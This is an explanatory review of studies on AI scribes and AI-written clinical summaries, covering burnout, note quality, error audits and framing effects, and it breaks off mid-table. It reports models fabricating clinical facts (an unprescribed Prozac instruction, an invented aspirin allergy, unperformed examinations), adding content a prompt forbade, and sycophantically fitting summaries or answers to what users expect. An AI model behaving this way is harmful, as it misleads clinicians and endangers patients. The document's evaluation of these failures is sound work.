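The case for scribes rests more on how clinicians feel than on time saved. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* covers 263 clinicians in six American health systems. After 30 days with a scribe, the share who reported burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. Their ratings of how well they could focus on the patient rose by 2.05 points on a ten-point scale, according to JUCM, and they spent 0.9 fewer hours a week on notes after hours. UCSF DoC-IT's *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* reports a larger drop in burnout, from 51% to 29%, in surveys of over 1,400 clinicians at Mass General Brigham and Emory Healthcare.

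Both of these studies compared clinicians before and after they got the scribe, so neither can separate its effect from the novelty of a new tool or the hopes of clinicians who wanted one. The UCLA trial is better evidence, and it still found that burnout scores improved by about 7%. But the physicians knew which group they were in, and Lukac and colleagues say the burnout results need confirmation in larger trials.

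The meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* rates the evidence on time saved as low in certainty, and its pooled estimates do not rule out that a new group of clinicians would see no benefit for burnout. It describes the fall in task load as significant for both products in the UCLA trial, but the trial's own interval for Nabla just includes zero.

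Rebecca Mishuris, senior author on the five-center study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time saved was unlikely to account fully for the reported falls in burnout. A plausible explanation is that typing during a conversation is tiring, apart from the time it takes. A doctor who no longer types can look at the patient and doesn't have to remember details until the evening. UCLA physicians felt that both products helped them engage with patients. NHS England's evaluation of more than 17,000 encounters found 23.5% more direct interaction time in appointments that were 8.2% shorter, according to Hassey and Gooch (2026) in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*.

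Hassey and Gooch, a doctor who gave up his own scribe, accept those figures but think the drawbacks may outweigh the benefits. They argue that clinicians do some of their thinking while they write the note. If so, a clinician who uses a scribe could miss an insight that was never in the conversation, and comparing the note with the recording would not reveal the loss.

Views also vary among users. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, one clinician at Penn Medicine called the scribe the biggest advance for outpatient primary care in decades. Others found that editing the drafts sometimes cancelled out the time saved. Users were as likely to advise colleagues against the scribe as to recommend it.

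### Whether the notes are as good as a clinician's

Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American veterans, compared the quality of notes written by AI scribes and by humans. Eleven AI scribes and 18 human note takers wrote notes from audio recordings of five simulated primary care visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing whether a human or an AI had written each one, according to HealthDay (2026). The scoring form covered ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organization, for a maximum of 50 points.

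The human notes scored higher in all five cases and on all ten qualities. The largest gap was in a case of acute low back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 points and the scribes' notes scored 20.3. On the five-point scale for each quality, the scribes trailed most on thoroughness (by 1.23), organization (1.06) and usefulness (1.03). Federal Practitioner reports that the gaps were wider in the recordings with background noise and with a speaker in a medical mask.

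The AI scribes did poorly, but the comparison favored the humans in some ways. The human note takers were physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), and they wrote outside a working clinic. The raters also scored the scribes' raw drafts, which a clinician is supposed to correct before signing. Contracts with the vendors prevented the researchers from reporting results for individual products, so a hospital cannot use the study to choose one.

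Scribes do better when their notes are compared with those from ordinary practice. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, researchers scored an AI note and a clinician's note from each of 18 outpatient appointments. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes had their largest advantage in organization and thoroughness, where the veterans' study found them weakest, but were slightly less accurate (4.67 out of 5 against 4.83). The sample is small, but the contrast with Reddy's result would make sense if busy clinicians leave out things that a note taker in a study would include. O'Kane and colleagues cite nursing research that found that 50.5% of the patient problems staff discussed aloud never reached the record.

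Some hospitals employ human scribes to write notes during visits. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study by Morey and colleagues that compared them with the AI scribe Abridge across 710 emergency encounters. Notes drafted with Abridge were about as good as those by human scribes for adults, but worse for children. Physicians also typed more themselves and spent longer on the notes when they used the AI.

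### Errors that patients found

Patients in England can read much of their own record, and some have found mistakes that their clinicians missed. After patients told its local branches that scribes were causing errors, Healthwatch England commissioned a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026 and invited people to send in their experiences, receiving 44. It published *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) in July, and the national press reported the errors at the end of August.

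One patient, also a health professional, reported a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Staff eventually corrected it and called it a typo. Another patient, who has a communication disability, read AI-generated notes in the NHS app that matched neither their memory of the appointment nor what they had meant to say. Stanciuc lists further cases from the watchdog. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another of a similar name. Another omitted a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. A third fabricated a doctor's instruction to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

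These stories show that errors get past clinicians and into records, but not how often, because the 44 people chose to write in. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes. One person wrote that a letter to their GP was more accurate than earlier ones. Patients can also catch some errors more easily than others. Someone who has never taken Prozac will notice it in a letter, but few patients would know that a doctor's examination finding is missing.

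In the poll, 48% of adults said they would be comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 28% would be when discussing mental health and 23% when discussing domestic abuse. O'Kane and colleagues report that some patients say they would censor themselves with a scribe in the room. Comparing the note with the recording would not detect this loss, because the patient never said the missing information.

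How much patients know about the tool affects whether they consent to it. In the UCLA trial, fewer than 10% declined the scribe. But in a study that O'Kane and colleagues cite, 81.6% of patients consented after a brief explanation and 55.3% after a fuller one that covered data storage and the companies involved. In the Healthwatch poll, nearly 90% of people who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used, though many of their appointments may not have involved one.

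### The missing comparison with the recording

None of these trials measured how often a signed note differs from what was said. UCLA asked physicians how often they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies. The average answer was "occasionally" (2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale). Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common, and physicians reported one mild safety event. Physicians cannot report errors they overlook, so the survey is limited evidence of the errors that reach the chart. The five-center study measured time and visits but did not examine the notes.

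Quality ratings only partly fill the gap. O'Kane and colleagues found that these scores did not consistently match clinical safety, and that notes tended to score higher for organization and readability than for accuracy. A well-organized note with one wrong dose can still score high. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University who has tested scribes, told Federal Practitioner that researchers had not yet studied the edited note that would go into the chart.

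Effects on patients are even less clear. UCLA Health calls for longer studies of the quality, cost and experience of care. A registered follow-up, *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience*, pools the trial's two scribe groups and compares their patients' reports with those of patients in the usual-care group.

Checking a signed note against the conversation requires a recording or at least a transcript, and products differ in how long they keep them. O'Kane and colleagues prefer automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects the patient's privacy, but if someone questions the note a year later, the only evidence left may be what the patient and the clinician remember.

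## How often AI summaries omit or misstate information

Most published error rates describe AI drafts that no clinician has corrected. Reviewers compare each draft with its source and mark the omissions, fabrications and alterations. The rates range from an unsupported statement in 1.47% of sentences to at least one error in more than 90% of notes, and much of the difference comes from how researchers count errors.

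### Hospital care under the models of 2023

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) studied 100 randomly chosen visits to the emergency department at UC San Francisco by adults who then went home. They asked two OpenAI models to summarize the emergency clinician's note from each visit (median length about 800 words). Two doctors training in emergency medicine then compared each summary with the note. Both models date from June 2023, so the results are not a guide to current products.

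| Summaries with at least one | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 50% | 47% |
| Fabrication | 64% | 42% |
| Alteration | 36% | 10% |
| No error of any kind | 10% | 33% |

GPT-4 made far fewer alterations than its predecessor, but it left out relevant information almost as often. Its summaries were also shorter (a median of 235 words compared with 370), which may have offset some of the improvement.

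The 42% fabrication rate is probably higher than a tool in a real hospital would produce. Of the reviewers' 48 comments on GPT-4's fabrications, 15 concerned gaps where UCSF had removed identifying details before the study. The model filled in these gaps, once with the word "headache", whereas a hospital's own software would read the complete note. Without those 15 errors, the rate would be between 27% and 42%, depending on how many of the same summaries contained other fabrications. Most of the remaining comments concerned material that is routine in such summaries, including follow-up appointments that nobody had arranged (11 comments) and advice on when to come back (7), which the model added even though the prompt had told it to add nothing that was missing from the note.

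GPT-4's omissions were mostly examination findings, scans and symptoms. One summary left out a concern that the patient had overdosed on Tylenol. A senior emergency physician scored each of GPT-4's errors for potential harm from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57. Only three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. In the worst one, the model filled another redacted gap by attributing a migraine patient's symptoms to a stroke. The other two were omissions. One summary did not mention that staff had triggered the hospital's stroke protocol, and another left out an eye pressure measurement.

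The model had to condense only a single note, which is easier than summarizing a real chart. Williams also led a comparison of summaries of whole hospital stays, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025). In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 senior physicians at UCSF reviewed two summaries for each of 100 stays of three to six days, one by a physician and one by a language model, without knowing which was which. The researchers ran the comparison in July 2024, so the model was no newer than that.

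The AI accounts averaged 2.91 errors each, 60% more than the physicians' accounts, which averaged 1.82. Reviewers found the AI accounts more concise and coherent but less comprehensive, and they rated overall quality about the same (3.67 out of 5 for AI and 3.77 for physicians) despite the difference in errors. They scored individual errors as about equally harmful, with averages of 1.35 for AI and 1.34 for physicians. Because the AI accounts contained more errors, reviewers gave them a higher harm score as a whole (0.84 against 0.36 out of 7), though both scores were low.

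*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) measured how much doctors edited summaries at NYU Langone, a New York health system, rather than counting errors. Epic's tool, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, drafted a summary of each of 100 general medicine stays from December 2023. Junior doctors read the chart for ten minutes, then had three minutes to improve either the AI draft or the summary the patient's own physicians had written, without knowing which it was. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text.

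Small and colleagues conclude that the AI drafts were of higher quality, but the comparison favored the AI drafts. The team spent six weeks writing a prompt to match its own quality standard, and the junior doctors then edited the drafts toward the same standard. The physicians had written their accounts during ordinary work. At least one author works for Epic.

Senior physicians then compared the edited versions in 200 evaluations. They rated the AI versions as more complete, the opposite of the result at UCSF. Length may explain this, since NYU's AI drafts were about 25% longer than the physicians' accounts. The senior physicians rated the physician-written version as freer of false statements in 52 evaluations and the AI version in 19, and found no difference in the other 129. Most of these differences were slight.

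Many of the false statements put events in the wrong order, which Small and colleagues attribute to limited context windows. Their tool had to summarize each note, combine those into daily summaries, and then summarize the differences between days before writing the final summary. Newer models can process the notes directly, so this problem should now cause fewer errors.

### The Stanford pilot

Stanford researchers tested a newer model on current patients, and the physicians treating those patients judged the summaries it drafted. They built a tool called MedAgentBrief on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran it from August 1 to October 11, 2025, in a 24-bed unit with 11 physicians. Every night it drafted a hospital summary for each patient from the admission note and the physicians' daily notes. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*,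 the tool wrote a first version from the admission note and the latest note, revised it against the other notes in date order, and added citations to reduce fabrications. The physicians received the drafts by email and could ignore them.

The unit discharged 384 patients in those ten weeks, and the physicians used AI text for 219 of them (57%). They gave feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, alterations in 20 and fabrications in 2. They judged that 88 of the drafts had no potential for harm even if left unedited, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. The other 11 had some potential for mild harm. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) gives 21 for mild harm, but that would bring the total to 110 drafts.

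According to the draft with the moderate rating, a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. The draft omitted that the patient had already completed a nine-day course and that the oral antibiotics were preventive, for an unrelated condition. A family doctor could have concluded that an infection was still being treated. Two independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk.

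These results are encouraging, and the fabrication rate is far below the 42% at UCSF. But the 100 drafts are not a random sample. The physicians gave feedback on 40% of the drafts they used and only 7% of those they didn't. If they ignored some drafts because of poor quality, the average draft was worse than these figures suggest. They may also have ignored drafts for other reasons, such as having already written the summary themselves.

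The omission rate is the least certain of the three. The researchers write that the omissions were "identifiable during physician review", but their data could include only omissions that a physician identified. *OmitEHR*, the test in which software searched the notes for facts that a summary might have missed, used the same Gemini model and found an average of 5.6 confirmed omissions per summary. Stanford's physicians reported any omission in only one draft out of four. The two teams used different prompts and different hospitals' notes, but the difference in results is so large that the search method probably explains much of it. Physicians who give feedback between patients will report the omissions they notice and care about, while software that compares every sentence will also find those that nobody noticed.

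The same caution applies to unsupported statements, since the LLM judge that checked ChatEHR's summaries that autumn found an average of 2.33 in each.

The omissions the physicians reported fell into three groups, according to TechTarget. Some drafts left out plans for stable long-term conditions, some failed to convey that a diagnosis was uncertain, and others mentioned a detail but gave it too little weight. Part of the 25% therefore reflects weak emphasis rather than missing facts.

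The drafts also included details that physicians might have missed. April Liang, a Stanford physician who co-wrote the study, described a draft that highlighted a patient's anemia, which had little to do with the hospital stay but mattered to the family doctor. She found the drafts most useful for complicated patients whom she had met shortly before they went home, though she would have been least able to check those drafts from memory.

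Burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a four-point scale, though the pilot had no control group. The median time spent on a summary fell by at most 2.9 minutes, which could be due to chance, but nearly a third of the physicians thought they were saving more than 15 minutes. Stanford switched the tool off in April 2026 in favor of a similar one from its record vendor, so the error rates come from a product the hospital no longer uses.

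### Errors in scribe notes

Audits of ambient scribes have mostly found that omissions are the most common kind of error. Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) found one of the highest shares in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*. They gave ChatGPT-4 the transcripts of 14 simulated visits, three times each, and checked the notes against a list of facts that each note should contain. They found 23.6 errors per case, of which 86.3% were omissions. In one case, the notes failed to recommend admitting a patient with pneumonia to the hospital. The model also made different errors each time, with only 53% of the facts correct in all three versions, so a clinician couldn't learn which parts of a note to check. The study used an old, general chatbot with a one-line prompt, so the number of errors is weak evidence of how many today's scribes make.

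*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) tested two commercial AI scribes. Junior doctors and researchers read aloud from scripts based on 11 real visits, and the doctors then looked for errors in the 44 draft notes. They found 127 errors in total, and 70% of the notes had at least one. Omissions made up 83% of the errors in one product and 54% in the other. Anderson and colleagues tested five products and found that omissions made up 76.3% of the errors.

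The most detailed recent audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), found a very different mix. It tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and collected 565 notes, most of them in August 2026. Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI. They have a commercial interest in showing that scribes need evaluation, but they do not sell a scribe, and they have published their findings, prompts and code.

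In 57 of the 142 consultations a British doctor talked to an actor, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40, so none involved a real patient. A language model, Claude Opus 5, searched each note for errors twelve times and proposed 13,678, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each of those, with a third model settling disagreements, and 618 remained. Some of these repeat the same mistake, and Fox and colleagues estimate that they represent about 265 distinct errors.

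Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%; 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one verified error. The scribes had no access to a patient record, so some made up details that a record would normally supply. One note gave a patient's name as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug, because the real name was inaudible. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented names, sexes and dates, the rate fell to 24.8%. That is the better figure for a scribe built into a hospital's record software, though such a scribe could also make errors this test could not detect, such as copying an old medication list.

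The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medications. A doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. If the patient were having a heart attack, that entry could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin when the patient needed it.

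Two of the three products also recorded physical examinations that had not happened. In one telephone consultation, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient but could not. The note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash. Notes from ten consultations contained errors of this kind.

The thumb splint example also comes from this audit. A clinician suggested the splint and immediately replaced it with a wrist brace, but two products recorded the splint as applied. Fox and colleagues could not place this error in any published classification, because the products had recorded a withdrawn suggestion as the final decision rather than inventing the splint or mishearing a "no". All the examples come from that single consultation, so Fox and colleagues can't say how common the problem is.

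Two clinicians checked samples of the verified errors without knowing what the models had decided. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 that she saw. This suggests most of the 618 verified errors are real. But the two clinicians also judged all 13 of the proposed errors they saw that the models had rejected to be real. Either the models rejected many true errors, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible mistake. Fox and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

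The rate ranged from 21.3% to 42.3% of notes across the three products. These figures are a poor basis for choosing a product, because the best-scoring scribe was given a written transcript while the other two had to process audio recordings.

### Errors per sentence, per note and as a share of errors

A review quoted in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, gives hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, but this range is hard to use without knowing what each percentage measures. The lower figure is a percentage of sentences and comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025). They had GPT-4 write notes from 25 recorded primary care consultations under 18 set-ups, producing 450 notes. Doctors checked whether the transcript supported each sentence of a note, then checked each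 sentence of the transcript for clinically relevant information the note had left out.

What Asgari and colleagues call hallucinations include statements that contradict the transcript, so in the terms used here they are commission errors. The same counts give very different impressions depending on the unit:

| | Commission errors | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 191 | 1,712 |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
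| Rate per sentence | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Average per note (450 notes) | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Share of all 1,903 errors | 10% | 90% |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

There were nine times as many omissions as commission errors, although the omission rate was only a little over twice as high. The omission rate is a percentage of transcript sentences, while the commission rate is a percentage of note sentences, and the transcripts had almost four times as many sentences as the notes.

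An average note had 29 sentences, and 1.47% of sentences contained a commission error. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day with these notes would therefore receive about 8 commission errors and 76 omissions daily. Most would be minor, but about 4 of the commission errors and 13 of the omissions would be major, which Asgari and colleagues define as able to change the diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

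The share of notes with at least one error is harder to work out because it depends on how the errors cluster. If no note had more than one commission error, 191 of the 450 notes (42%) would contain one. If the errors fell at random, about 35% of notes would have at least one commission error and about 98% would have at least one omission. Errors usually cluster in difficult consultations, so the true shares are probably lower. A rate of 1.47% per sentence could still mean a commission error in a quarter or a third of notes.

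The average also combines set-ups with very different error rates. In one, GPT-4 broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from those, making 25 major commission errors and 47 major omissions in 25 notes. With a different prompt, the same model made 1 major commission error and 10 major omissions on the same consultations. The 1.47% includes the worse version, which nobody would deploy. Asgari and colleagues mostly work for Tortus AI, a London company, and the best set-ups are closer to what such a company would sell.

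Another problem is that most scribe audits report omissions as a share of errors, which doesn't show how many errors there are. If a vendor eliminated every fabrication and alteration and changed nothing else, the omission share would rise to 100% even though the notes had improved. The share is still useful for deciding what a reviewer should look for. In Biro's test, the product with an omission share of 83% left out 2.5 things per note and the one with 54% left out 1.5, but both had nearly the same total number of errors per note.

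### How strict the reviewer is

Even when two audits use the same unit, their reviewers may disagree about what counts as an error. To measure how much this matters, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge the 1,295 proposed errors from a fifth of their notes under two instructions, keeping everything else the same. The strict instruction, used in the main audit, told the model to reject a proposed error if it could defend the note at all. The lenient one told it to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

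| Reviewer | Instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of upheld errors from 9.3% to 79.0%. The lenient reviewer kept every error that the full panel had upheld and added 889 more. GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the same strict instruction. By comparison, adding a second model and a tiebreak hardly changed the result.

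With the same scribes and the same consultations, the reported rate of one note in three could have been one in two or nearly every note. Fox and colleagues say that neither the strict nor the lenient instruction gives the true rate. The strict figure is closer to how often a note might hurt someone, while the lenient one is more useful to a hospital estimating how much correcting its staff will have to do. The experiment tested only how reviewers judge proposed errors, not how many errors the first search missed, and those would add to any of these figures.

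Error rates in scribe vendors' studies also varied with how the notes were reviewed. Fox and colleagues cite one company's study in which the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reviewers accepted reasonable clinical inferences as supported. In another vendor's study, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%.

The reviewing standard also helps explain why omissions make up only 23.1% of the errors in Fox and colleagues' audit, against 54% to 86% in the audits by Kernberg, Biro and Anderson. Fox and colleagues' first search found many possible omissions, but the panel upheld only 6.1% of them, compared with 24.6% of the possible fabrications. Reviewers can fairly easily check whether a transcript mentions a drug, but whether a note should have mentioned a symptom is a matter of opinion, and a reviewer instructed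 to defend the note can nearly always argue that the symptom was unimportant. The panel also excused an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note, although a doctor who looks for allergies under "allergies" might miss one recorded in another section. This accounted for 10 of the 40 rejected omissions that the researchers examined.

Omissions tend to make up a larger share of errors in audits where reviewers searched the source more systematically for missing facts. Asgari and colleagues' doctors read every sentence of the transcript and found that 90% of errors were omissions. Kernberg and colleagues used a checklist and found 86%. Biro's junior doctors, who read the draft notes and marked what they noticed, found 54% and 83%. The audits differ in too many other ways for this to prove anything, but the pattern fits the contrast between Stanford's physicians and the *OmitEHR*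 software. It also suggests that studies relying on what readers happen to notice, such as UC San Diego's, undercount omissions more than other errors.

The audits' results are more similar when they count the same thing. In Fox and colleagues' audit, 15.4% of notes had a verified omission. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians who rated their own scribe's drafts reported an accidental omission in 18% of them. Both methods likely undercounted omissions, so the true figure is probably higher.

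### Errors in clinicians' own notes

An AI error rate means little without a comparable rate for clinicians. In the blinded UCSF comparison, physicians made fewer errors overall but were just as likely as the model to include statements that the notes did not support. Healthcare Innovation quotes the researchers as suggesting that physicians may have known things about the patient that nobody had written down. A reviewer with only the notes would count such true statements as fabrications. The physicians may also have misremembered what happened. The first explanation would make their true error rate lower than 1.82 per summary, but it cannot account for unsupported statements by a model that reads only the chart.

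Other comparisons usually favor the clinicians by a small margin. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers scored physician-written and AI-generated notes for the team taking over a patient from the emergency department. The physicians' notes averaged 4.90 out of 5 for correctness and the AI notes 4.52, with a narrower gap for completeness (4.16 and 4.00). Scores like these tend to cluster near the top of the scale, a problem Mehri and colleagues acknowledge in their Groningen study, and this clustering can hide real differences between writers.

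In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, the AI summary received the higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases. Raters preferred those summaries partly because they left out less. However, one AI summary gave the correct dose of a patient's diabetes drug but made up the doctor's reason for increasing it. The summary said the disease was getting worse, whereas the record showed that the patient had tolerated the starting dose and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test.

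For AI scribes, Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison in which reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes from the same visits. Both figures came from a single yes-or-no question. The physicians were in the room, so some of the hallucinations reported in their notes are probably artifacts of the question rather than real errors.

Asgari and colleagues say that their best set-ups made major errors at lower rates than earlier research had reported for human notes, which were at least 1 error and 4 omissions per note. However, the human figures do not appear to be limited to major errors. One of the team's best prompts produced 0.04 major commission errors and 0.4 major omissions per note, but about 0.3 commission errors and 3.4 omissions when minor errors are included. Those totals are still slightly better than the human figures, but different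 reviewers counted the errors in the human notes, and a slightly stricter reviewer could reverse the result.

In a second paper by the Composo team, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined 98 notes written by clinicians for two public collections of consultations. Researchers often use these as reference notes, treating them as the correct answer when they score an AI's note. All 98 contained at least one material discrepancy with the transcript, with an average of 10.7 per note in the British collection and 7.1 in the American one. Missing facts made up 56% of discrepancies of all grades in the British notes, so the clinicians who wrote them also erred mostly by leaving things out.

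The audit of the clinicians' reference notes used a different standard from the one applied to the scribes, 31.3% of whose notes had a verified error. The results therefore don't show that clinicians write worse notes. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the audit's standard demands more than good clinical practice does, since a doctor may leave out a fact on purpose to keep a note short. Asgari and colleagues' doctors counted about 4.2 errors per AI note on 25 consultations from the same British collection. Nobody applied the same test to the AI and clinician notes, so this figure and the 10.7 for clinicians don't show that AI makes less than half as many errors.

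The discrepancies undermine studies that score AI notes against reference notes. Suppose a woman with a painful knee tells her doctor about an old ulcer, and the doctor leaves it out of the reference note. An AI scribe that recorded the ulcer would lose points for adding information, while one that omitted it would get full marks.

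## Changes of emphasis, certainty and framing

A summary can shift the emphasis of a record even if every sentence is true. It may put a minor problem first, drop the word "possible", or leave out an earlier test result that would show the patient getting worse. Stanford's physicians reported weak emphasis in some of their drafts, but such shifts are harder to count than wrong doses because a reviewer has to judge what a reader will conclude from the text.

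### The argument that accuracy is not enough

The best-known argument for worrying about these changes is *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy*, a JAMA opinion article by Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan from January 2024. The University of Maryland School of Medicine, where Goodman and Morgan are professors, publicized it as a warning about biased decisions and misdiagnosis. They mainly argue that there are many accurate ways to summarize one record, and that differences in "length, organization, and tone could all nudge clinician interpretations" (quoted in Healthcare Innovation).

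EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* describes tests of ChatGPT-4 on a few de-identified documents. Repeated runs of the same prompt on the same discharge documents produced summaries that listed different conditions and emphasized different parts of the history. Summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions also differed in clinically meaningful ways depending on whether the prompt mentioned a concern about a heart attack or pneumonia. In a third example, a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the model's summary added "fever", which completes the usual picture of pneumonia and could lead a doctor to a diagnosis they would not otherwise have made.

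Comparing the summary with the X-ray report would show that the fever is fabricated. The heart attack and pneumonia summaries are more troubling because each could pass that check. Goodman, Yi and Morgan blame sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to expect. McDonald (2024), in *Say hello to sycophantic summaries and AI hallucinations*, quotes their warning that such summaries risk "a confirmation bias that could increase diagnostic error". A doctor who suspects pneumonia and says so in the prompt may get back facts selected to fit that diagnosis and mistake them for independent support.

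Some of this is the tool working as intended. A cardiologist who asks for a cardiac history should get one, without unrelated conditions such as bunions. But when the doctor's suspicion is wrong, a focused summary tends to leave out the facts that would correct it. The article gives examples rather than rates, and it calls for clinical studies of how different summaries affect care.

Later work confirms that models can be too agreeable about medicine, though it did not test summaries. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* reports a test of five models on 50 illogical requests, such as telling people to take acetaminophen because Tylenol had new side effects. The models could match the two names to the same drug, but OpenAI's three GPT models still complied every time. The most resistant model, one of Meta's, complied 42% of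 the time.

### One chart, two accurate summaries

Suppose the invented woman with the painful knee comes back a month later because she is short of breath. Her chart contains these facts:

- She still takes the blood thinner apixaban.
- Two years ago she had a bleeding stomach ulcer.
- Two months ago a cardiologist wrote that her chest pain was almost certainly muscular, and booked a stress test only as a precaution.
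- Her hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, was 12.9 g/dL six months ago and 10.1 last week.
- For two weeks she has been short of breath on the stairs, and her ankles are slightly swollen.

One accurate summary puts the evidence for a heart problem first: "Two weeks of breathlessness on exertion, with ankle swelling. Cardiology saw her two months ago for chest pain; stress test pending. Takes apixaban. Past stomach ulcer with bleeding. Latest hemoglobin 10.1."

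Another summary starts with the blood test: "Hemoglobin has fallen from 12.9 to 10.1 in six months. She takes apixaban and had a bleeding stomach ulcer two years ago. Two weeks of breathlessness on exertion, with slight ankle swelling. Cardiology thought her recent chest pain almost certainly muscular; precautionary stress test pending."

A doctor who reads the heart version would probably order an electrocardiogram and a heart ultrasound to look for heart failure. One who reads the blood version would ask about black stools, repeat the blood count the same day and consider whether the ulcer is bleeding again. Both responses are reasonable, and a careful doctor might do both. But if the patient is bleeding, a week of heart tests while she keeps taking a blood thinner could be dangerous.

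The heart version contains no false statements and includes the ulcer and the low hemoglobin. It differs from the blood version mainly in its order and in omitting two small details: the earlier hemoglobin value, which readers need to see the fall, and the cardiologist's reassuring opinion of the chest pain.

Psychologists attribute the opening's influence to two biases, which *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* describes. People can give too much weight to an early cue (anchoring), and once they have a hypothesis, they look for evidence that supports it and discount the rest (confirmation bias). With heart failure in mind, the doctor will see the swollen ankles as confirmation and may attribute the low hemoglobin to age. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality research, similarly warns that a believable diagnosis from an AI model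 may discourage clinicians from thinking of rarer ones.

### Whether readers make different decisions

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest test of Goodman's argument on human readers. GPT-4 played both doctor and patient to turn 100 written case descriptions into conversations, then rewrote the patient's answers in each as a short third-person account. Thirty-six medical students read the cases, three to each version, and decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed resources such as a test or a referral.

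Readers of the summaries recommended managing at home over 30% more often than readers of the original descriptions, and recommended resources about 20% less often. They also agreed with each other less. Four language models given the same texts hardly changed their recommendations, so asking a model how a summary would affect a doctor may give false reassurance.

The result fits Goodman's argument, but it can't show that emphasis was the cause. The simulated patient answered only what the simulated doctor asked, so facts could be lost before GPT-4 wrote the summary. The students' decisions also shifted in the same direction when they read the conversations themselves. Gourabathina and colleagues accept that lost or obscured information may be the explanation. The study had no correct answers to compare the decisions with, so the extra home care may have been sensible in some cases. Experienced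 doctors might also react differently from students.

### Suspicions that turn into diagnoses

Doctors write "possible pneumonia" to tell colleagues how strong the evidence is and that they should keep looking. If a summary drops "possible", the next doctor may treat the pneumonia and stop looking. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured how often this happens. In 1,200 hospital documents, they used software to find 9,184 phrases that expressed how certain the writer was about a finding, from "no evidence of" through "likely" and "possible" to "rule out". Three models then summarized each document for a colleague taking over the patient's care, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that told them to stick to the source and keep uncertain statements uncertain.

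| Model | Prompt | Findings kept | Kept findings with the same certainty | Kept findings stated as definite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
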